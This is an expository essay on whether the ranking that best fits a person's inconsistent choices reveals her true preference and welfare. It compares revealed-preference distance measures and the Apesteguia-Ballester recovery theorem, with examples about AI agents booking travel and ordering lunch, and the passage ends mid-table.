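# Inconsistent Choices and Welfare: Does the Best-Fitting Preference Count as the True One?

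## Inconsistent choices and the preference behind them

Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If a person takes the train when a coach was also running, economists infer that the person prefers the train. The textbook version works when all of a person's choices fit one ranking of the options, but often they do not. Economists can still compute the ranking that comes closest to the choices, and some treat that ranking as what the person really wants. Whether this is justified has become a practical question, because people now let software choose for them and somebody has to judge whether it chose well.

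A user who travels often between two cities has booked seventeen trips herself. On eight of those days, only the train and the coach were running, and she took the train every time. On six days, the train drivers were on strike, and she took the coach rather than fly. On the other three, the coach was full, and she flew rather than take the train. Each habit makes sense on its own, since the train is more comfortable than the coach, the coach is cheaper than the flight, and the flight is faster than the train. Together, they form a cycle. She now has an AI agent book her trips, and all three options are open for the next one. Whichever option the agent books, she has always chosen one of the other two over it.

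She could write the agent an instruction, but instructions leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. In their experiment, 267 people each made thirteen choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing how they choose. One agent received only the choices and another only the prompt, and each predicted thirteen new choices by the same person. The agent with the choices got 74% right on average, and the agent with the prompt got 71%. An agent given only two past choices did as well as the one given the prompt, so past choices are fairly informative and take little effort to provide. The percentages measure agreement with what people chose, whether or not it was good for them.

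### When choices fit a single ranking

A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice. A *consistent preference* is a complete ranking of the options without cycles. For any two options, it places one above the other, and if it places a above b and b above c, it places a above c. A ranking accounts for a person's choices if the person chose the highest-ranked option from every menu.

Paul Samuelson started the revealed preference approach in 1938. Economists had by then officially given up utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction, yet Samuelson found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in much of even the most modern demand theory. He proposed to begin from purchases. His weak axiom of revealed preference, in the words of Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, requires the revealed preference relation to be asymmetric: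 a person who takes a when b was available should not, on another occasion, take b when a was available. In symbols, if the person takes a from menu A and a different option b from menu B, then a and b must not both belong to both menus:

not {a, b} ⊆ A ∩ B.

The traveller passes this test. No two of her menus share more than one option, so she could not reverse herself directly. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, call this local consistency and note that it does not guarantee a single ranking. Ruling out her cycle requires the strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker added in 1950. The notation a S b means that the person took a from a menu that also contained b. The strong axiom forbids any chain of different options that returns to its start, a₁ S a₂ S … S aₖ S a₁. If a finite record of choices contains no such chain, at least one complete ranking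 accounts for it, since one can always fill in the missing comparisons without creating a cycle.

The difference between the two axioms comes from gaps in the record. Suppose the traveller had once chosen from all three options. Taking the train would conflict with the days when she flew although the train was available, and taking the coach or the flight would conflict with her choices on other days. Any cycle of this kind becomes a direct reversal once the data include the larger menu. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler state the condition for a complete record, one that covers every possible menu. A single ranking can account for all the choices if and only if, whenever the person chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from every smaller version of that menu that contains it.

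Shopping data need a slightly different condition, because prices decide what is on the menu and a shopper may be indifferent between two baskets. Let xₜ be the basket a consumer buys at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·xₜ be what it costs. Write xₜ R xₛ if the other basket xₛ cost no more at the time (pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ), and xₜ P xₛ if it cost strictly less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, says that there is no sequence of purchases with

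x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁.

A café customer could commit a violation over two days. On the first day, coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and she buys four coffees and one tea for 9, although one coffee and four teas would have cost 6. On the second day, the prices are swapped, and she buys one coffee and four teas for 9, although four coffees and one tea would have cost 6. On each day, she pays 3 more for a basket that she turns down on the other day.

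It is easy to see why someone who maximizes utility, in the sense of a number that rises with how much she likes a basket, must satisfy GARP. Along the chain utility can never rise, and at the last step it must strictly fall, so the first basket would have to be better than itself. The converse is the surprising part. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem as the equivalence of four claims about any finite set of purchases:

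- Some preference accounts for the purchases, on the condition that near every basket there is another that the consumer likes better.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function accounts for the purchases.

The condition in the first claim excludes a consumer who is indifferent to everything, since total indifference would fit any data. A computer can quickly check the inequalities in the third claim, which also yield the utility function. Each purchase sets an upper bound on the utility of a basket x, uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ), and U(x) is the lowest of these bounds. For the basket xₜ itself, the lowest bound is uₜ. For any basket the consumer could have afforded that day, the term pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, so its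 utility is at most uₜ, and xₜ was therefore the best basket within her budget.

The theorem establishes that a suitable utility function exists. It does not show that the consumer has this function in mind, and usually many different functions fit the same purchases. The same problem arises when the chooser is a machine. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI agent as a rule that picks one option for each menu, but the agent may misread the menu. In one of their examples with three options, the agent's recommendations reveal only that it ranks x above y, and z could rank anywhere. An agent can therefore agree with its user in every recommendation without sharing her preference.

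Real choices often fail these tests. Davies (2007), in *Decision Behavior*, cites an experiment from 1969 as evidence that preferences run in cycles in some contexts. In it, Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, found many violations of the axioms in household food purchases. Most were small, measured by how much money someone could have extracted from the household by exploiting them, and the study could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and the data noisy. When violations are small, it is tempting to find the nearest consistent preference and proceed as if the choices had been consistent.

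### Two jobs for one preference

Carrying on as before means using a preference for two purposes, which Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) name at the start of *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. A preference gives a simple and powerful account of what a person does, and it is a tool for judging what is good for that person. An economist who knows that the traveller prefers the train can predict her next booking and can also say that a new rail link benefits her.

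While economists assumed that choices were consistent, they could use the same preference ranking to describe people's choices and to measure their welfare. If one ranking accounts for every choice, economists do not have to explain any choice away. If the record also covers every menu, only one ranking fits, so they do not have to pick among candidates. They can then read welfare off the ranking if they assume that people choose what is better for them by their own standards. Consistency does not prove this assumption, since a person can consistently ruin his health, but respect for people's own judgement lends it some support, and for a long time many economists accepted it without further argument.

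The ranking train, coach, flight contradicts three of the traveller's seventeen bookings, and every other ranking of these options contradicts at least six. It is therefore her *best-fitting preference*, the consistent preference closest to her choices under a stated measure of distance, which here is the number of bookings it gets wrong. It describes her choices well enough for forecasting demand for rail travel. Treating it as a verdict on her welfare also implies that she took the worse option on three occasions, and that an agent which books her a flight when the train is running serves her badly. The bookings don't establish either claim, because they would be the same if flying had been best for her on those occasions.

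Apesteguia and Ballester ask how far behaviour departs from the standard model and how to extract welfare information from it, and they answer both questions with one calculation. Their distance counts, for each choice, the available options that a ranking places above the chosen one, and they describe the result as a welfare loss. But passing over a higher-ranked option is a loss to the traveller only if the ranking is the one that matters for her welfare, and the calculation selected the ranking for its closeness to her choices.

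### The argument in five premises

The step from closeness to welfare, and from there to a judgement on an AI system, needs several assumptions that are easy to run together. Written out, the argument is this:

1. The person has one consistent preference.
2. Where her choices depart from it, she has made a mistake.
3. The chosen measure of distance picks that preference out.
4. Satisfying it makes her better off.
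5. The system under judgement did not shape her choices, and those choices carry over to the ones the system now makes.

Therefore an evaluator can score the system by her best-fitting preference.

Premises (1) and (2) together posit a *true preference*, a ranking that the person holds and sometimes fails to act on. Researchers who study recommendation algorithms often make a similar assumption. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), for instance, models users as having true interests that their actions may not reflect. Premise (3) identifies the true preference with the one the computer found. Adding premise (4) gives the *welfare reading*, on which the best-fitting preference shows what is better for the person as well as describing her choices well. This would be enough to judge her past bookings, but an evaluator also needs premise (5) to judge the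 agent's bookings.

The conclusion is attractive because the alternatives are weak. In a simulation, researchers can write the true preference into each artificial person. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) does this with 250 simulated travellers and compares its recommenders with an "oracle" that knows each traveller's preferences perfectly, which gives an upper limit on achievable welfare. No one can look up a real user's preferences this way, so it would be useful if the best-fitting preference counted as the true one. It would also help check whether an AI agent is faithful to the person it acts for. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxing people who delegate economic decisions to AI agents, calls delegation faithful when the agent represents the person's welfare and productivity correctly and gives no weight to any objective of its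 own. Checking that the agent represents welfare correctly requires knowing what the person's welfare is.

Developers of language models reason in a related way when they train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces that practice to revealed preference theory, and lists among its core assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality means satisfying them as far as possible. These assumptions are broader than premises (1) to (5), which concern a single person and a record of her choices.

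Each of the five premises can be false while the others hold, and the same seventeen bookings are compatible with each of these failures. Premise (1) is false if the traveller has no ranking of the three options, which may be so if comfort decides one comparison, price another and speed the last, and she has no more settled preference. Alternatively, she may rank the train first but have flown three times on purpose to keep a nervous colleague company. The computed ranking is then correct, but the flights were not mistakes, and an agent that would have booked them for her loses marks.

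Premise (3) fails if she makes certain mistakes too often. Suppose she prefers the flight to the train and the train to the coach, but took the coach six times because she misread the baggage fee on the airline's site. She has a true preference and departs from it only by mistake, yet the ranking that best fits her choices puts her favourite option last. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) describes the general problem that we can't infer preferences from choices when people find it hard to process information about their options.

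The computer might also get her ranking exactly right, and she might still be better off without the train because the longer journey deprives her of sleep that she needs and keeps underrating. In that case premise (4) would fail, and no improvement in the measure of distance would fix it.

As for premise (5), her next trip may be with two small children, and her solo bookings are little evidence of what she would prefer then. Or the company that makes the agent may also run the site where she made those bookings, and may have listed the train first until she came to like it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people's preferences are partly constructed through their interactions with AI systems. If that happened here, the agent would score well for satisfying a preference that its maker had helped to produce.

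## What makes one preference closer to the choices than another

The ranking train, coach, flight fits the traveller's bookings best because it conflicts with only three of the seventeen. Counting wrong choices is an obvious way to measure closeness, and when every menu has two options, there is little else to count. With larger menus or prices, the size of a mistake can matter too. Someone who takes the worst of ten options has arguably strayed further from her ranking than someone who takes the second best, and overpaying by a hundred euros looks worse than overpaying by one. Economists have built measures on each of these ideas. These measures can yield different best-fitting rankings from the same choices, and when they do, premise (3) is true of at most one of them.

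### Choices to discard and better options passed over

Write f(A, a) for the share of all recorded choices in which the person faced menu A and took option a, and x ≻ a if a ranking places x above a. Several of the measures share one form. Given a ranking, each choice has a cost, which is zero if the person took the top-ranked option in the menu. The distance between the ranking and the choices is the average cost,

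Σ f(A, a) · cost(A, a),

and the best-fitting preference is the ranking with the lowest average.

Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed a measure in 1985 that amounts to a cost of 1 for every choice that contradicts the ranking. The average is then the share of choices that one has to discard before the ranking accounts for the rest. Apesteguia and Ballester count the better options that the person passed over:

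cost(A, a) = |{x ∈ A : x ≻ a}|.

This gives the *swaps distance*, named for the number of options one would have to swap with the chosen one to make a choice fit the ranking. The ranking with the smallest swaps distance is the *swaps preference*. Choosing the third-best of three options adds 2 to the swaps distance and 1 to Houtman and Maks's measure. A choice from a menu of two always adds the same amount to both.

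Suppose a user has ordered lunch a hundred times through an app that lists whichever of three restaurants, x, y and z, are open that day. The table shows how far her orders depart from each of the two rankings that fit them best.

| Open | Orders | Passed over, x ≻ y ≻ z | Passed over, x ≻ z ≻ y | Discarded, x ≻ y ≻ z | Discarded, x ≻ z ≻ y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x 20, y 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
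| x, z | x 20, z 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| y, z | y 9, z 11 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| x, y, z | x 20, y 8, z 2 | 12 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | **33** | 37 | 31 | **29** |

Both measures put restaurant x first. Any ranking that doesn't put x first has at least 60 options passed over and 58 orders to discard. But the swaps measure selects x ≻ y ≻ z, while Houtman and Maks's measure selects x ≻ z ≻ y. If x closes for good, an AI agent that follows the first ranking will order from y, and one that follows the second will order from z.

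The disagreement comes from ten orders that she placed with y or z when all three were available. All ten are inconsistent with both rankings, so Houtman and Maks's measure discards them either way. That leaves the twenty days when x was closed, when she chose z 11 times and y 9 times. The swaps distance also uses the ten orders. She chose y in eight of them and z in two, so across all menus containing both, she chose y 17 times and z 13 times.

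Whether the ten orders are evidence about y and z depends on why she placed them. They are very good evidence if she sometimes tires of x and goes to her next favourite. But if y is directly below x in the app and her thumb slipped, they are no evidence and are better discarded, even though the totals are the same in both cases. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps preference is the true one if her mistakes meet a certain condition, but that condition is an assumption that one has to defend separately.

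### Cuts in the budget

Where options have prices, one can express a mistake in money. Afriat suggested in 1973 that economists should ignore comparisons in which the rejected basket was only slightly cheaper. A purchase xₜ reveals a preference over another basket xₛ at efficiency level e if

e · pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ.

At e = 1 this is the ordinary comparison, and as e falls, fewer comparisons count. The critical cost efficiency index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes it as the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality. Each day the café customer spent 9 and turned down a basket that cost 6, so her index is 6/9, or two thirds, and the corresponding distance is one third.

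To compare this with the other measures, let w(x, A) be the smallest share of the budget that one has to remove from menu A to make x unaffordable. Hal Varian's index, from 1990, allows a different cut for each choice. In the version that Apesteguia and Ballester use, it averages the cuts, and the cost of a choice is the cut that prices out every better option:

cost(A, a) = max {w(x, A) : x ∈ A, x ≻ a}.

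Afriat's index uses the same cuts but takes the largest in the record instead of the average. Dean (2015) points out in *Testing for Rationality* that a single crazy choice can therefore ruin the score, and that further violations of equal or lower severity don't change it. Setting every w to 1 in Varian's formula gives Houtman and Maks's measure again.

An index based on budget cuts can rank the less frequently chosen option first. Suppose the lunch user has a 10-euro voucher that gives no change. Restaurant x charges 6 euros and y charges 8, so a budget cut of 40% plus a cent makes x unaffordable, and a cut of 20% plus a cent makes y unaffordable. With both open, she orders from x 60 times and from y 40 times. If x is better, her 40 orders from y each need a 40% cut to fit that preference, for a total of 40 × 0.4 = 16. If y is better, her 60 orders from x each need a 20% cut, for a total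 of 60 × 0.2 = 12. Varian's index therefore ranks y first. Afriat's index would rank y first even if she ordered from x 99 times and from y once, because it compares only the sizes of the cuts, 40% and 20%.

She gets no change from the voucher, so the prices have no bearing on which lunch is better for her. Apesteguia and Ballester argue more generally that the monetary values of options need not match their welfare ranking. A defender of the budget measures could reply that they were designed for shoppers who do care about the money they have left. But the meaning of the score is disputed even for those shoppers. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) constructs a consumer whose tastes shift between purchases and shows that the score can improve as her tastes become less stable. The problem lies in the budget cuts themselves, so it also affects Varian's index and the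 money pump index. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the Critical Cost Efficiency Index as a measure of how close a consumer comes to getting her utility at the lowest possible cost, and argues that interpreting it poses no difficulty. This reading gives the score a clear meaning relative to some utility function, but no reason to believe that the function is the consumer's own.

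Researchers also choose a measure because it suits their data. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses Houtman and Maks's measure for a survey application because Afriat's requires shrinking each budget toward a fixed point, and the setting has no single natural point to use. That is a sensible reason when the aim is to score consistency, but a weak one when the same calculation also decides which option is better for someone.

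The money pump index measures inconsistency in money without selecting any ranking. For a cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, the amount that someone could extract is

p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₖ·(xₖ − x₁),

and the index adds up these amounts over all cycles. The café customer's cycle yields 3 + 3 = 6. No ranking appears in the formula, so there is nothing to vary until the total is lowest, and the answer is 6 whichever basket she really prefers. The same is true of measures that count violations of an axiom.

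An example from Dean shows the difference. A person chooses *a* when *b* is $1 cheaper, *b* when *c* is $1 cheaper, and *c* when *a* is $10 cheaper. The money pump is worth $12, but ignoring either of the first two comparisons breaks the cycle at a cost of only $1. Ignoring the first leaves the ranking *b*, *c*, *a*, and ignoring the second leaves *c*, *a*, *b*. A measure based on the cheapest way to break cycles therefore does point to rankings, though here it points to two. One can also find a preference while measuring waste in money. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) minimizes the wasted share of total spending over possible utility functions and shows that the result is a version of Afriat's index.

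### Seven axioms

Apesteguia and Ballester support their measure, the swaps distance, by proving that it is the only measure, up to the choice of unit, that satisfies seven axioms.

- *Continuity*: a small change in how often the person makes each choice changes the measure only slightly.
- *Rationality*: the measure is zero exactly when one ranking accounts for all the choices.
- *Concavity*: merging two records gives a score at least as high as the weighted average of their separate scores.
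- *Piecewise linearity*: the possible records fall into as many groups as there are rankings, and within a group the score of a merged record equals the weighted average.
- *Ordinal consistency*: the cost of a rare mistake does not depend on how the person ranks options outside the menu.
- *Disjoint composition*: if two menus have only option a in common, a rare mistake of taking a from the combined menu costs as much as taking it once from each of the two.
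- *Neutrality*: renaming the options makes no difference.

Most of these axioms are requirements one would place on any measuring instrument. Piecewise linearity is more specific because it ties each record to a ranking, and the money pump index violates it. But the axioms only restrict how a record of choices turns into a number, and none of them refers to a true preference or to anything that is good for the person apart from her choices.

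Houtman and Maks's measure satisfies every axiom except disjoint composition, so the result for the lunch data depends on that axiom. The axiom allows an order of y from {x, y, z} to be split into two orders of y, one from {x, y} and one from {y, z}. This is how eight orders that she placed while x was open become eight choices of y over z. Apesteguia and Ballester offer two reasons for the axiom. The first is practical, since the axiom reduces a large data set to a table of pairs. The second is that standard welfare economics builds on pairwise comparisons, so a measure of welfare loss should as well. Even if her welfare ranking consists of pairwise comparisons, it doesn't follow that each choice from a large menu reveals several of them.

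Neutrality is also questionable because, together with ordinal consistency and disjoint composition, it gives equal weight to every better option passed over. Someone who picks the slightly worse of two coffees adds one to the total, and so does someone who picks the medicine she is allergic to over the one she needs. Apesteguia and Ballester accept that neutrality loses its appeal when the analyst knows more about the options. Without neutrality, the other six axioms allow a separate weight for each pair of options, and choosing a adds the sum of w(x, a) over all better options x in the menu.

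Weights of this kind can easily reverse the result. Suppose the evaluator of the lunch orders decides that taking z when y is better is one and a half times as bad as any other mistake. The ranking x ≻ y ≻ z implies thirteen such mistakes, so its total rises from 33 to 39.5 and x ≻ z ≻ y wins with 37. The heavier penalty for missing out on y pushes y down to last place because all these measures select the ranking under which the person's mistakes are least serious overall. The voucher example works the same way. This method charitably assumes that people's mistakes are as minor as their choices allow, although people also make serious ones.

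### How far the measures agree on real choices

Apesteguia and Ballester tried their swaps distance on an experiment by William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry, in which 128 participants aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from eleven menus of bundles of two goods. They considered only rankings that place more of both goods above less. The choices of 70 participants fitted such a ranking perfectly. Among the other 58, the swaps distance had a rank correlation of 0.97 with Houtman and Maks's measure and 0.51 with Afriat's index. The average swaps distance was 0.13 for the 7-year-olds, 0.07 for the 11-year-olds and 0.08 for the adults.

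Even the two highly correlated measures sometimes rank two people in opposite orders. Two of one adult's eleven choices must be discarded for the rest to fit a ranking, compared with three of an 11-year-old's. But the adult passed over five better options in total, and the 11-year-old only three. One of the 7-year-olds scores well on Afriat's index, at 0.125, even though three of that child's choices must be discarded and the child passed over six better options.

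Agreement between measures also depends on the data. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, computed three measures for the drinks purchases of 267 American households. Afriat's and Varian's indices had a rank correlation of 0.92, but Houtman and Maks's measure correlated at only 0.64 with Varian's and 0.44 with Afriat's. These correlations compare scores, and two measures can give similar scores but still select different rankings, as they do for the lunch orders, where the lowest averages are 0.33 and 0.29.

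When measures disagree about who is more consistent, an independent standard would help. Ribeiro, in *Comparative Rationality*, proposes that Alice's choices are at least as rational as Bob's if hers fit a ranking on every group of menus where his do. This criterion leaves many pairs of people unranked, but in one experiment, existing measures contradicted at least 20% of the comparisons it does make. It can therefore reveal a flawed measure of consistency, but it can't replace the best-fitting preference because it doesn't identify what anyone prefers.

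Apesteguia and Ballester treat a low distance as a reason to trust the swaps preference and a high one as a reason for caution. This rule of thumb seems reasonable but has exceptions. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) objects that the swaps distance largely ignores violations of stochastic transitivity, the condition that someone who usually takes x over y and y over z should also usually take x over z. Suppose two people each make a hundred choices from every pair of three options. The first takes x over y, y over z and x over z sixty times each. The second takes x over y and y over z ninety times each, but z over x fifty-five times. Only the second person's majorities form a cycle, yet her swaps distance is 0.25, lower than the first person's 0.40.

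*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person whose decisions are shared between two mental systems, and finds that the distance can be larger when she chooses rationally more often. This happens in an example that compares two cases, where the swaps preference is the true one in both. A low distance can therefore be a poor guide to how often someone acts on her preference.

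### Ties, long computations and missing best fits

Sometimes two rankings are equally close. If the coach had been full on three more days and the traveller had flown each time, the ranking train, coach, flight would contradict six of her bookings, and so would flight, train, coach, which moves the flight from last place to first. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such ties almost never occur if the shares f(A, a) can take any value. They add that this no longer holds when, for example, the record contains exactly one choice from each menu, although ties become rarer as the number of options grows. An evaluator with a small record should check for ties before calling any ranking the best-fitting preference.

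Finding the closest ranking is also hard. Three options allow 6 rankings, ten allow more than 3.6 million, and twenty allow about 2.4 quintillion. The swaps distance requires only a table of c(x, y), the number of times the person took y while x was available. A ranking's total swaps distance is the sum of c(x, y) over all pairs in which it places x above y. Minimizing this sum is the linear ordering problem, which economists already knew from arranging the sectors of an economy by their place in production. Exact algorithms exist for it, as do faster ones that give good approximations. Dean notes that Houtman and Maks's problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Afriat's index, by contrast, is quick to compute. For a platform with thousands of items, the so-called best-fitting preference may in practice be a well-fitting one that an algorithm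 found in the time available.

With a finite number of options, at least one ranking must be closest. With shopping data, there may be no closest utility function, because baskets can vary by any amount and there are infinitely many functions to try. In the café customer's case, for every utility function, another fits better. Suppose a function ranks her second day's basket, which was mostly tea, above the first. Her second purchase can then be optimal, but on the first day she wasted slightly more than 3, because a tea basket with a few drops missing would still have been better than what she bought and would have cost a little less than 6. A function that makes the tea basket only marginally better brings the waste closer to 3, but if the two baskets are exactly equal, both purchases are wasteful and the total jumps to 6.

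Chen and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. If purchases violate GARP, no continuous and increasing utility function minimizes Varian's index or the version of the swaps distance for budgets, which measures the size of the affordable region that the consumer should have preferred to her purchase. The same holds for least squares, which looks for the smallest change in the purchased baskets that makes them consistent:

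min Σ ‖xₜ − x̃ₜ‖², where some utility function accounts for the baskets x̃ₜ

(more precisely, the lower limit of such sums, possibly with weights). Afriat's index rarely has a minimum, but Houtman and Maks's measure always does because it counts whole choices. Only 16 of the 267 households satisfied GARP, so the other 94% had no best-fitting utility function under many of the standard measures.

A tiny change in a basket can turn consistent purchases into inconsistent ones, so a measure must either jump or give a perfect score to some purchases that violate GARP. Continuity and rationality, two of the seven axioms, are compatible when there are finitely many options, but Chen and colleagues show that no measure of shopping data can satisfy both counterparts for baskets and prices. They suggest relying on comparisons that hold for all utility functions that fit well enough, which gives up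 on a single best-fitting preference.

Another way out is to consider only utility functions of a particular form, such as a formula with a few adjustable numbers for a person's attitude to risk. A best fit may then exist, but it may fit badly because the formula is wrong for that person. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, developed a method for telling this apart from inconsistency. In the 2014 version of the paper, Halevy and colleagues extend Varian's index to a measure of how badly a given function fits, and split it in two:

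distance to the best function of the chosen form = inconsistency + misspecification.

The distance between a person's choices and a utility function has two parts. Inconsistency is the part that remains whatever form the function takes, and misspecification is the part added by the chosen form. In the 2013 version of their paper, Halevy and colleagues applied this split to an earlier experiment on choices under risk. They found that departures from expected utility, the standard theory in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, were more frequent and more pronounced than previous work had suggested.

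An example by Apesteguia and Ballester shows why the second term, misspecification, matters for welfare. Let x and y be lotteries, and let z and w be the same lotteries with every chance of winning cut in half. Under expected utility, a person who ranks x above y must also rank z above w. Suppose that in ten choices, someone takes x from {x, y} four times, y from {x, y, w} three times and w from {z, w} three times. Without the expected utility requirement, the swaps preference is x ≻ y ≻ w ≻ z, which needs 3 swaps to match the choices. With it, the closest ranking is y ≻ x ≻ w ≻ z, which needs 4. The inconsistency is 3 and the misspecification is only 1, but imposing the requirement reverses x and y. If expected utility is wrong for this person, an evaluator who imposes it will conclude that y is better for her than x, partly because of the three choices from {z, w}, where neither x nor y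 was available.

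## When the closest preference is the true one, and when it is not

We can find a best-fitting preference for any record of choices, even choices made by rolling dice. Premise (3), that the measure picks out the true preference, therefore needs separate support. Apesteguia and Ballester support it for the swaps distance with a theorem. They assume that a person has a true preference but sometimes fails to follow it, because she overlooks an option, miscalculates, misunderstands the choice or picks the wrong option by accident. If her mistakes meet one condition, no ranking is closer to her choices than the true one.

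### The condition and the theorem

Write ≻ for the true preference. A person's choices satisfy *monotonicity* if, for any two options with x ≻ y,

Σ f(A, x) ≥ Σ f(A, y),

where both sums run over all menus A that contain x and y. The inequality must be strict if the record includes the menu {x, y}. In words, over all the menus that offered both, the person took the better option at least as often as the worse one. She may take y more often from some menus as long as she makes up for it in others.

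The theorem has two parts. If the choices satisfy monotonicity, the true preference is a swaps preference, so no other ranking has a smaller swaps distance. If the record also covers every menu, the true preference is the only swaps preference. The proof uses only menus of two, so the second part holds as long as the person has chosen at least once from every pair.

Suppose the lunch user's true ranking of the three restaurants is x ≻ y ≻ z. On the days when x and y were both open, she ordered from x 40 times and from y 13 times. For x and z, the counts are 40 and 7, and for y and z they are 17 and 13. In every pair, she ordered more often from the restaurant she truly prefers, so monotonicity holds and the swaps preference matches her true ranking. For y and z, monotonicity holds only because of her orders on the days when all three were open.

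The proof starts from any ranking other than the true one. Somewhere in it, two neighbours must be in the wrong order, because a ranking with all its neighbours in the right order is the true ranking. Call them a and b, with b directly above a although a ≻ b, and exchange them. No third option lies between them, so every other comparison stays as it was. The exchange matters only for choices of a or b from menus that contain both. A choice of a no longer passes over b, and a choice of b now passes over a. The swaps distance therefore changes by

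Σ f(A, b) − Σ f(A, a),

which is zero or negative if monotonicity holds. The new ranking also has one fewer pair in the wrong order than the old one. Repeating the step leads to the true ranking, and the distance never rises on the way. The true ranking is therefore at least as close to the choices as the one at the start, which could have been any ranking. If the record includes every menu of two, each exchange strictly lowers the distance, and no other ranking can tie with the true one.

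In the lunch orders, the ranking z ≻ y ≻ x is the reverse of the true one, and under it the user passed over 97 better options. Swapping y and z lowers the total by 17 − 13 = 4, to 93. Moving x above z then lowers it to 60, and moving x above y lowers it to 33. The same difference of 4 separates the two best-fitting rankings.

Monotonicity does not give the other measures this guarantee. Houtman and Maks's measure selects x ≻ z ≻ y for the same hundred orders, so it gets the user's ranking wrong if x ≻ y ≻ z is true. The budget measures can fail with only two options. If x is better but the person sometimes takes y, Afriat's index finds the right ranking only if pricing out x requires no larger budget cut than pricing out y. Varian's index finds it only if

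w(x, A) / w(y, A) ≤ f(A, x) / f(A, y).

With the lunch voucher, the cut for x was about twice the cut for y, so the user would have to order from x about twice as often as from y before Varian's index ranked x first.

### Mistakes that satisfy the condition

Whether the theorem is useful depends on how often people's mistakes satisfy monotonicity. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that mistakes satisfy it in three families of models that economists commonly use.

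In a random utility model, a person judges each option with an error, U(x) = u(x) + ε(x), and takes the one that seems best. The errors within a menu are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose x is worth 5 and y is worth 4, and one day she overrates x by 0.5 and y by 2. She takes y, because 6 is more than 5.5. If the errors were swapped, x would seem worth 7 and y only 4.5, and she would take x. So each case in which she wrongly takes y is matched by an equally likely one in which she takes x, and in further cases she takes x with or without the swap. She therefore takes x more often than y, even if errors are larger in some menus than in others.

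The argument requires that errors about both options have the same distribution. Suppose she always judges x correctly, at 5, but overrates y by 2 in 60% of cases and underrates it by 3 in the other 40%. Her errors about y average zero, yet she takes y 60% of the time. This could easily happen if x is a restaurant she knows well and y is one she judges by its photographs.

In a tremble model, the person takes the best option with a fixed probability above one half and otherwise slips. In one version, she is equally likely to take any of the other options after a slip. With three options and a 20% chance of slipping, she takes the best, second-best and worst options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. In another version, she then tries for the second-best option and may slip again, which gives 80%, 16% and 4%. In both versions, she is never more likely to take a worse option than a better one. In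 the first version, her choices from the full menu don't show which option is second-best and which is worst, but her choices between those two alone do.

A choice-control model describes someone who can reduce her mistakes by making an effort. For each menu, she picks the probabilities p(x) that maximize

Σ [p(x) u(x) − c(p(x))],

where c is the cost of giving an option a particular probability. If she gave a worse option a higher probability than a better one, she could exchange the two probabilities. Her effort would cost the same and she would get better options on average, so the original probabilities can't have been optimal.

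In these models, the person chooses the better of two options at least as often as the worse one in every menu, which is a stronger condition than the theorem needs. The best option in each menu is therefore the one she chooses most often. This means the true ranking leaves the fewest choices to discard, so Houtman and Maks's measure recovers it too. The theorem therefore gives someone who believes in one of these models no reason to prefer the swaps distance. The swaps distance has an advantage when mistakes favour a worse option in some menus but cancel out across all of them.

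### What the choices can reveal about the condition

Monotonicity relates a person's choices to her true preference. An evaluator can observe only the choices, but he can check whether any ranking would satisfy the condition. For the traveller, none does, because her choices form a cycle. The theorem therefore does not support her best-fitting preference, which ranks the train first, the coach second and the flight third.

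That ranking may still be the true one, since monotonicity is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. If the three flights were mistakes, the computer found her true preference even though the theorem did not guarantee it. A short record could also show three flights by chance even if she would take the train over the flight more than half the time in the long run, but the probability of this is below one in eight if her choices on different days are independent.

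When some ranking does satisfy the condition, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it is the true one. Suppose two people use a lunch app that offers restaurants x and y. The first truly prefers x, but the app shows it far down the screen and she notices it only 30% of the time. She orders from x whenever she notices it and otherwise from y, so she orders from y 70% of the time. The second user truly prefers y, but 30% of the time she taps x by accident. Their records look the same:

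| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | x ≻ y | y ≻ x |
| Source of mistakes | notices x 30% of the time | taps x by accident 30% of the time |
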